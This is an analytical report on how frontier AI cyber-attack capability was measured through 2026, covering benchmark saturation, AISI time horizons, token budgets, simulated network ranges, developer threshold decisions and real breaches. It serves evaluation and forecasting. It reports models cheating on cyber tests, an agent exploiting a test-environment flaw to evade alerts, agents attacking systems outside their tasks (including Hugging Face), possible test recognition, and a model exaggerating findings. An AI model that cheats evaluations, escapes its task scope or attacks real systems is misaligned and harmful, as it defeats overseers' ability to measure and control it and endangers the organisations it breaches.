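Research judgement is hard to score, but a program can usually check whether a hacking attempt worked. Evaluators have therefore built many automatic tests of cyber ability. By 2026 the strongest models scored close to the maximum on many of these tests, so those tests could no longer support a claim that the models were incapable of serious cyberattacks.

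### What capture-the-flag tasks test

Most of these tests are capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises that Goemans and colleagues used as proxies in their safety case template. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of them by the experience a person would need. Of these, 18 are for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight for experts with ten years or more. The skills tested include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code).

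Each task tests a few skills in isolation, on a system that has a weakness to find. Nobody defends the system, so a model isn't penalized for being easy to detect or for failing many times. The tasks are also fairly short. The longest in AISI's suite would take an expert about 12 hours, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and can take experts weeks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor realism, limited complexity and weak representation of defensive monitoring as reasons to go beyond these exercises.

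These omissions all make an exercise easier than a real attack, so the exercises were most useful to developers while models still failed them.

The exercises can still provide evidence of uplift. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study that gave people eight hours and a chatbot running a frontier model from August 2025. Novices and technical users, including some with a cybersecurity background, still found the harder exercises very difficult. RAND says users without cyber expertise can now solve all of them with an AI agent. The safety case template asks whether a model can raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, and this result is close to direct evidence that it can. RAND adds that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests of offence alone don't measure.

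### Scores near the ceiling

In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time when AISI allowed it up to 50 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

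Public benchmarks are becoming saturated too. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judges that Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" it. The article says the same of CyberGym, in which a model has to trigger crashes from descriptions of 1,507 known vulnerabilities. A model can saturate a test without scoring 100% if some of the tasks are faulty. Epoch found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the right vulnerability, and suspects that the true share is higher.

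The developers' scoring rules can also bring models closer to the maximum score. For its professional-level exercises, OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each and reports "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a given exercise 20% of the time would score 93% on it (1 − 0.8¹²). The rule makes sense if an attacker can keep trying, but it shows little of the improvement in models that already succeed occasionally.

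In spring 2026, some commentators mistakenly concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because many of the benchmarks they used were close to saturated, and partly because some results came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The gap between the two models became visible on newer tests such as ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

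ExploitBench didn't stay useful for long. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the test supplies the flaws, their patches and debugging tools, and that OpenAI warned that Astra might have seen the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different one. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's announcement, reports that Astra scored only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. If that figure is right, much of the perfect score may have come from memory.

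Cheating can inflate scores too. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations attempted it. Inflated scores make it harder to tell what a model can do, but they don't show that the model is incapable. To support that claim, the developer would have to show how badly the model does without memory or cheating.

Models still score well below the maximum on some harder tests. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, requires a model to complete whole attack scenarios. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 36.7%.

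Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, as opposed to exploiting known ones, so it looked at records of real flaws instead. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries.

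### The AI Security Institute's cyber time horizons

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) applies METR's time-horizon method to AISI's capture-the-flag suite. AISI works out the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that each model completes with 80% reliability. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks. For the rest, it used experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low.

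AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. It acknowledges that these settings understate what the models can do. The limit allows comparisons between old and new models, and without it the newest ones succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. With these settings, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite.

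In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, its estimate for 80% reliability was 4.7 months, measured since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. This estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. The 4.7-month estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software tasks, which is some evidence that the pace isn't specific to AISI's exercises.

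Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI could no longer tell how long a task had to be before the models started to fail, so the upper bounds on their time horizons became very loose.

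### How far the trend missed

Anyone who had used either trend as a forecast would have been badly wrong. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and announced Mythos Preview 190 days, or about 6.2 months, later. With a doubling time of *D* months, a horizon that starts at 16 minutes should by then have reached

*H* = 16 × 2^(6.2 / *D*) minutes.

The table gives the result for each of AISI's estimates, along with the date on which the same trend would reach eight hours.

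| Doubling time | Forecast horizon, 7 April 2026 | Forecast date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 27 minutes | January 2029 |
| 5.0 months (slowest, with one model left out) | 38 minutes | October 2027 |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 40 minutes | August 2027 |
| 4.1 months (fastest, with one model left out) | 46 minutes | June 2027 |

Mythos Preview was solving the eight-hour tasks by the spring of 2026, more than a year before the earliest of these dates. The narrow range of 4.1 to 5.0 months reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of past models, not the chance that the next model might break from the trend.

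One weakness of the comparison is that Sonnet 4.5 may not lie on the trend line. AISI elsewhere describes it as below the cyber frontier of its time, and a higher starting point would make every date earlier. But with a doubling time of 4.7 months, the frontier would have had to start at 3 hours 11 minutes, about 12 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, to reach eight hours by April 2026.

The second weakness is that solving six long tasks doesn't establish an eight-hour horizon. If Mythos Preview could reliably solve 80% of all possible tasks of that length and never the other 20%, it would still solve all six in a random sample about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). AISI also fits its horizons to results on the whole suite, including failures on shorter tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, estimates a horizon of roughly two hours for frontier models with the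 2.5-million-token limit. If that is about right for April, the 40-minute forecast was too low by a factor of three, and models were about seven months ahead of it.

Epoch AI reached a similar figure using a different method. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

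A developer with a fourfold safety margin would have been covered if the true horizon was two hours, but not if it was eight. AISI never offered its curve for this purpose. It says the fit is not a prediction, and that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

### The effect of token budgets

The two-hour figure depends heavily on the token limit. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated frontier horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14, according to *More compute, more capability*. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

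Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that the number of tokens rose roughly in line with the time a person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure on one of them may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

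Newer models also make better use of a large token budget than older ones, so a fixed limit understates their ability more and makes progress look slower than it is. Over the past year's models, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. Too small a budget therefore makes a forecast's starting horizon too short and its doubling time too long, and the two errors add up.

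Earlier work by AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

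Most attackers could afford these budgets. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. A developer that reports a low score from a small budget has therefore measured only what a model does for an attacker who spends very little.

Extra tokens help most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, such as hacking, where it can see whether an exploit runs. AISI found no gains from extra tokens on a health benchmark, where every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so overall scores can rise from one model to the next while some specific abilities decline.

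### An independent estimate

The main outside check on AISI's horizons comes from Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia. The group used METR's method on 291 tasks, and its founder, Peters, says in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the study drew on ten professional security practitioners. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

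Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months lies between AISI's two estimates. The agreement is meaningful because the groups used different tasks. AISI wrote its own suite, while Lyptus used seven benchmarks, most of them public, with tasks from a few seconds to nearly seven hours long. Models may have seen some of the public tasks in training, so Lyptus's horizons are more likely to be inflated. Both groups also found that the newest models they tested were above the trend. According to *Import AI 452*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were above both of Lyptus's trends, two months before Mythos Preview exceeded AISI's.

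Larger budgets had the same effect in Lyptus's study. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave the model 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed. Some of this gain may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget. Also, 10.5 hours is much longer than any task in the study.

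An earlier version of the work shows how much a horizon estimate can depend on method. In June 2025, Peters estimated a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models. He noted in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that models had only one attempt at each task in that research. With a doubling time of about five months, the almost five doublings from six minutes to 3.1 hours should have taken about two years, but the new estimate came about eight months later.

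Much of the jump must come from better measurement. Some of the human times in the first study came from Cybench, which records how long the fastest competing team took. A typical expert would take longer, so these times understate the tasks' length. Peters agreed in a discussion of *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) that this could explain a lot of the gap between his horizons and METR's. The doubling time hardly changed between his two studies, but a forecaster who started from the first study's six minutes would have predicted the later horizon well over a year too late.

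### Simulated networks

To test whether models can carry out an attack from start to finish, AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks of machines with a series of weaknesses that lead to a final objective. The main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far a model got even if it didn't finish.

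The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI gives its strongest models ten attempts at each range, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
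| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Shown on a chart, no figure stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Shown on a chart, no figure stated | 3 of 10 | None |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 11 | None | Not published |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 17 | 1 of 10 | Not published |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development. Epoch AI identifies the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview as the one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, and the first as an earlier internal version. Each checkpoint had only ten attempts, so the difference between three and six completions could be chance. But the newer checkpoint was also the first version of any model to finish Cooling Tower, which also suggests that it was more capable. A developer that tests one checkpoint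 and releases a later one may be relying on an outdated result.

The first checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower is also easy to misread. The checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections of the range, so AISI learned almost nothing about whether it could attack industrial equipment. AISI adds that it can't tell from the results alone whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. If the problem was planning, a better scaffold might fix it without any change to the model.

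Budget matters even more here than on the short tasks. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6, so the attacker in the safety case template, who has $1,000, could afford 11 attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 11 attempts (1 − 0.9¹¹). On a live network, early failures might alert the defenders and make later attempts harder.

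Ten attempts are also too few to rule much out. A model that completes the range 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 straight failures, which would cost around $25,000 at $85 per attempt. A large developer could easily afford this, and that many failures would make a claim of inability much stronger.

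The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI and reported that, by the summer, four publicly released closed models had already solved The Last Ones. The most capable US models finished 28.5 of the range's 32 steps on average, and the best two completed all 32 in six and seven of ten attempts. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and planned to publish Kimi K3's weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

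Shortly before this, AISI had estimated that open models trailed the cyber frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It based the estimate on GLM-5.2, which matched a four-month-old model on the short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on the ranges. Developers of open models can therefore claim for somewhat longer than their closed rivals that their models are incapable of serious cyberattacks, but they can't recall the weights if the claim proves wrong.

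Kimi K3 broke through a whole simulated network, but on ExploitBench it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved this on an average of 20 of 41 flaws. Attacks on poorly maintained systems don't always require difficult exploits, so a developer that tested only exploit development might have wrongly concluded that a model like Kimi K3 couldn't carry out a serious attack.

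### Defenders and stealth

The simulated networks test much of what capture-the-flag tasks leave out. To complete The Last Ones, a model must make a long plan, recover from its mistakes and use what it finds on one machine to reach the next. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone has given it access.

AISI doesn't extend this conclusion to well-defended networks. Its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The ranges are built with a route to the objective, and the model doesn't have to find its own way into the network. In early 2025, Ghanem had described plans for ranges with defensive tools, but the two that AISI used for these results didn't have them.

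This gap matters for the capability thresholds because OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets" and its Critical level to hardened ones. A developer could therefore accept every range result and still argue that its model was below the threshold. That argument would rest on a lack of evidence, since a range without defenders can't show that defenders would have stopped the model.

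Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on individual cyberattack challenges in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% in simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, compared with Sol's 51%. Evasion is the skill most likely to limit attacks on defended networks, and a forecast based on the average of the three scores would miss how little it improved.

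Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, and that its use in attacks could pose meaningful risk to real systems. Irregular saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. OpenAI nevertheless treats Astra as having reached the Critical level, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". Both statements may be true, since a system can be well protected without being fully hardened, but an evaluator's conclusions depend heavily on where it draws that line.

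AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. In July 2026 it was comparing a new range with an existing one, in 122 runs with seven models. As of late November, the latest horizon and range results on AISI's blog were those for Kimi K3, so nobody outside the companies could extend AISI's published trend to Astra.

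## How developers' cyber claims ended

A claim that a model is incapable ends only after someone at the developer compares a test result with a threshold and decides what it means. OpenAI published several such decisions between November 2025 and September 2026 and explained them in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI judged models from the same period under their own rules, and some of their decisions are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's.

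### Strong scores, but below High

In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (18 November 2025), OpenAI reported that all the severely harmful cyber incidents it had studied required the same three skills. The attackers had to find advanced exploits, carry a whole attack through to a goal, and work consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched each skill to a test: professional-level capture-the-flag tasks for exploits, its own cyber ranges for whole attacks, and CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, for consistency.

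A model had to excel on all three tests for OpenAI to rate it High, but excelling on all three did not guarantee that rating.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% of the capture-the-flag tasks, up from 27% for GPT-5 in August, and passed most of the range scenarios. OpenAI still judged the capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench scores to be under its thresholds. It put most weight on consistency, arguing that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, rule out attacks at scale. This is a debatable reason for calling a model incapable, because an attacker who can check the model's work may be able to tolerate its mistakes.

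Irregular, the outside security company that later tested Astra, found the model only about as good at hacking as GPT-5, or slightly worse. The model solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement in its own tests to compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Irregular had access to compaction but too little time to experiment with it. Better elicitation probably explains much of why the model looked like a large advance in OpenAI's tests and no advance in Irregular's.

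OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating. It also asked for harder cyber tests, faster investment in safeguards and continued efforts to make sure outside testers were drawing out the model's full ability. It recommended considering whether routes to cyber harm beyond the framework's two were worth evaluating. OpenAI said it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

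### High by precaution

Three weeks later, on 10 December 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. The post described High differently from the framework. A model could qualify either by developing working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or by meaningfully assisting complex intrusions. The first sounds closer to the framework's Critical level, while the second is easier to meet than automating such intrusions. A forecast that used the post's definition would therefore have been about a different event from one that used the framework's.

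OpenAI's next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, also stayed below High. According to its system card, it had the company's best capture-the-flag score so far but was still not consistent enough to reach that level.

OpenAI changed its verdict on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* reported that the new model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI was not certain that the model had High capabilities, but treated it as High because it could not rule that level out.

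GPT-5.3-Codex showed little or no improvement over its predecessor on two of the tests. It matched the earlier model on capture-the-flag tasks and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. If the CVE-Bench result was decisive, the threshold was between 87% and 90%.

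The difference was clearer on the cyber ranges. OpenAI had added four harder scenarios, which lowered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's pass rate from 82% to 60%. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, including two of the four new ones. On the 11 older scenarios, it passed only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had. OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so these figures are little help in judging how consistently a model succeeds.

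Irregular's results make the change of verdict look even less like a jump in ability:

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verdict | Below High | Below High | High, by precaution |
| OpenAI's 11 older range scenarios | 7 passed | 8 passed | 10 passed |
| Irregular, simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
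| Irregular, evasion | 53% | 52% | 53% |

On all three of Irregular's measures, GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High. The comparison isn't exact, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding tool and the older models in Irregular's own scaffold. Still, it would have been hard to tell from these results alone which model had crossed a threshold.

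GPT-5.3-Codex also failed the range scenario that came closest to an actively defended network, in which tripping too many defences temporarily locks the model out. In early attempts it got past the alerts through an oversight in the test environment, but it could no longer complete the scenario after OpenAI fixed the oversight. This failure was evidence against High capability, but under OpenAI's rule, the company could not rule High out once a model had passed all the necessary tests.

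Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a firmer claim on X than the company made in its own announcement. He wrote that this was OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The announcement said that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. A forecasting question that resolved on "OpenAI says a model has reached High" would have resolved differently depending on which statement the judges read.

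### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI kept its later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High until August. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The post cited expert assessments and internal evaluations from "the past few days", but gave no scores.

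This precautionary determination was more disruptive than the one in February because the Critical level calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, with systems that read the model's reasoning and can trigger an interruption of risky activity. These precautions slowed OpenAI's own research.

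By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold. It could no longer use the tests that had kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High less than ten months earlier, because models had saturated both the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench. OpenAI replaced them with harder benchmarks, most of which compare Astra with Sol:

- On 262 compiled programs that models had to reverse engineer, Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%. The programs came from private code, so neither model should have seen them in training.
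- On 22 targets resembling software in OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown.
- On Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven in the hardest tier.

These results show that Astra is much better than Sol, but outperforming a High model doesn't establish that Astra is Critical. The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to contribute ideas or steer the research. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to compromise the public release.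 It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

The browser and operating-system results best fit the first of the framework's two routes to Critical, which requires working zero-day exploits in many hardened systems. Those results cover only two systems, so the argument that the "many" requirement was met depends on Irregular's results, which included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets.

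OpenAI's summary of the finding is slightly looser than the definition in its framework. The summary refers to "well-protected" systems where the framework has "hardened" ones, and to an absence of step-by-step guidance where the framework requires no human intervention. A stricter reader could have left Astra at "cannot rule out". The difference matters little for safety, since the framework would require much the same safeguards either way. But using 1 September as the date when models acquired the capability depends on how the definition is interpreted as well as on measurement.

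### Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Google's verdicts changed less. Google placed Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at its alert threshold for cyber but below the critical level. It reached the same verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents.

Google's method also starts from real attacks, but it focuses on their cost. For the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind studied several high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and considered how much AI could reduce it. As an invented example, suppose an attack costs $1 million and a model halves the cost of a $200,000 step. The attacker saves $100,000, or 10% of the total. A model can therefore score very well on hacking tests without making a serious attack much cheaper.

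Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, describes the tests behind one of Google's earlier verdicts. Google tested autonomy with capture-the-flag tasks from undergraduate to professional level, and uplift with eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using them and operational security, which includes staying hidden. The model crossed the alert threshold for uplift but did not reach either of the two cyber levels then in force, one for autonomy and one for uplift.

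Google sets alert thresholds marginally below its critical levels, yet Gemini 3 Pro and its successor three months later were both between the two. The critical level may be further from the alert threshold than "marginally" suggests, or Google's models may have improved slowly at the skills its cost estimates depend on. The February verdict is also old for this field. A more recent source for Google's position is the card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October 2026.

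Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its July 2025 comparison. When Claude Mythos Preview began completing whole simulated attacks, Anthropic limited it to selected companies, the sort of restriction OpenAI's framework would apply once OpenAI had formally determined that a model had reached its cyber threshold. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for the successor, Mythos 5, either. It could be as cautious as OpenAI without one, but outsiders had no dated determination to compare with a forecast and no published standard for judging whether Anthropic had acted in time.

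Meta and xAI add little to the chronology. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have all published frameworks that identify advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The group conceded in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating thresholds for these threats "can be challenging". Meta's Muse Spark scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which is at least consistent with a claim that the model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. xAI assessed cyber ability alongside weapons and harmful manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which it published the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

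### Why similar models got different verdicts

Evaluators have run CyScenarioBench on models from several developers, so its scores can be roughly compared across them. The figure for Sol follows from Irregular's statement that Astra's average success rate was 32 percentage points higher than Sol's.

| Model | Developer's cyber verdict | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | 0% |
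| Gemini 3 Pro | At alert threshold, below critical level | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, by precaution | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No formal threshold | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | about 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No formal threshold | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No formal threshold | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 59% |

Three models that scored zero received three different verdicts. A test on which weak models all score zero can't distinguish between them, so these three may have differed in ways it missed. But the High rating covers scores from zero to about 27%, a wider range than the gap between Sol and Mythos 5, so the rating gives only a rough idea of how capable a model is.

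Definitions probably explain most of the difference between Google and OpenAI, because only Google's level depends on expected harm. OpenAI also has no intermediate status for a model that might have reached High, so it classifies such a model as High, whereas Google can say that a model has reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. The two classifications could reflect much the same evidence, but only OpenAI concedes that it can no longer claim the model is incapable of serious cyberattacks.

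The same definition applied to GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, and the evidence differed slightly, but the later model fell on the other side of the threshold. Any threshold produces cases like this, so the date when a developer determines that a model has crossed one isn't necessarily the date of a jump in ability.

Judgement mattered most for Astra and Mythos Preview. OpenAI had to interpret "many" and "hardened", and Anthropic had to decide whether to restrict a model when no rule required it to. On this one benchmark, Mythos Preview scored much closer to Sol than to Astra, so OpenAI might have rated it High rather than Critical. That is only a guess, since Anthropic tested it under different conditions and nobody has published a rating of it under OpenAI's standard.

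### Attacks on real organisations

Monitoring deployed models gave companies evidence that their tests could not. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The attackers got into a small number of them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

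A successful break-in at a real organisation is direct evidence of what a model can do outside a test, without the weak inference that a test score requires. One success is enough to show that the model, with whatever help it had, could breach that organisation's defences on that occasion. After July 2026, no developer could credibly say that frontier models were unable to break into real companies without a person directing each step.

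The espionage campaign also makes it much harder to argue that unreliable models can't contribute to serious attacks. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made things up, yet the attackers still had some successes. People made the main decisions, so the campaign is evidence of uplift to a capable group rather than of full automation. That month and the next, OpenAI was still citing occasional mistakes as a reason to rate its models below High. This can be consistent with the campaign, because OpenAI's threshold concerned automation at scale, where mistakes may matter more.

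None of these incidents proves that the models could cause the severe harm the frameworks describe. Breaching a company is very different from shutting down a power grid, and the organisations breached may not have been well defended. The number of failed attempts also matters, but outsiders rarely know it. In the Hugging Face incident, the number of agents suggests that few ordinary users could pay for a similar effort.

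The conditions also differed from public use. OpenAI says retrospective testing led it to believe that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the agents' success counts against a claim of inability but is little evidence of what a customer could have done with the same models. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards and had an obvious interest in finding that they worked.

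Incidents also depend on what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI later simulated the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did, though it may have recognised some of the tests, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges for its alignment evaluations in general. Even so, the number of incidents could fall while ability rises, so a year with few incidents would not let developers claim again that their models are incapable of serious cyberattacks.

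In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described the incident and its verdict on Astra as distinct signs of growing risk, and said that Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI had not designated any earlier model as Critical. If those ratings were right, a model below the highest threshold can breach a real company, and a forecast of when models will reach Critical would give no warning of that kind of incident.

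### The dates against the warnings and trends

OpenAI's warnings about its models reaching High were accurate but vague. The company treated a model as High 79 days after saying this would happen "in the near future", and 57 days after saying it was planning for each new model to reach that level. Almost any date within a year would have fitted the first statement. OpenAI also ran the tests, chose the thresholds and made the decision, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of foresight than an outside forecaster's would be.

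The capture-the-flag score rose from 27% to 76% in three months, which left little room for another such rise. From this, too, a forecaster could have expected the test to stop being useful early in 2026, and by February the score had stopped improving. But much of the earlier rise came from compaction, so the forecaster might have mistaken better elicitation for a steady trend in the underlying models.

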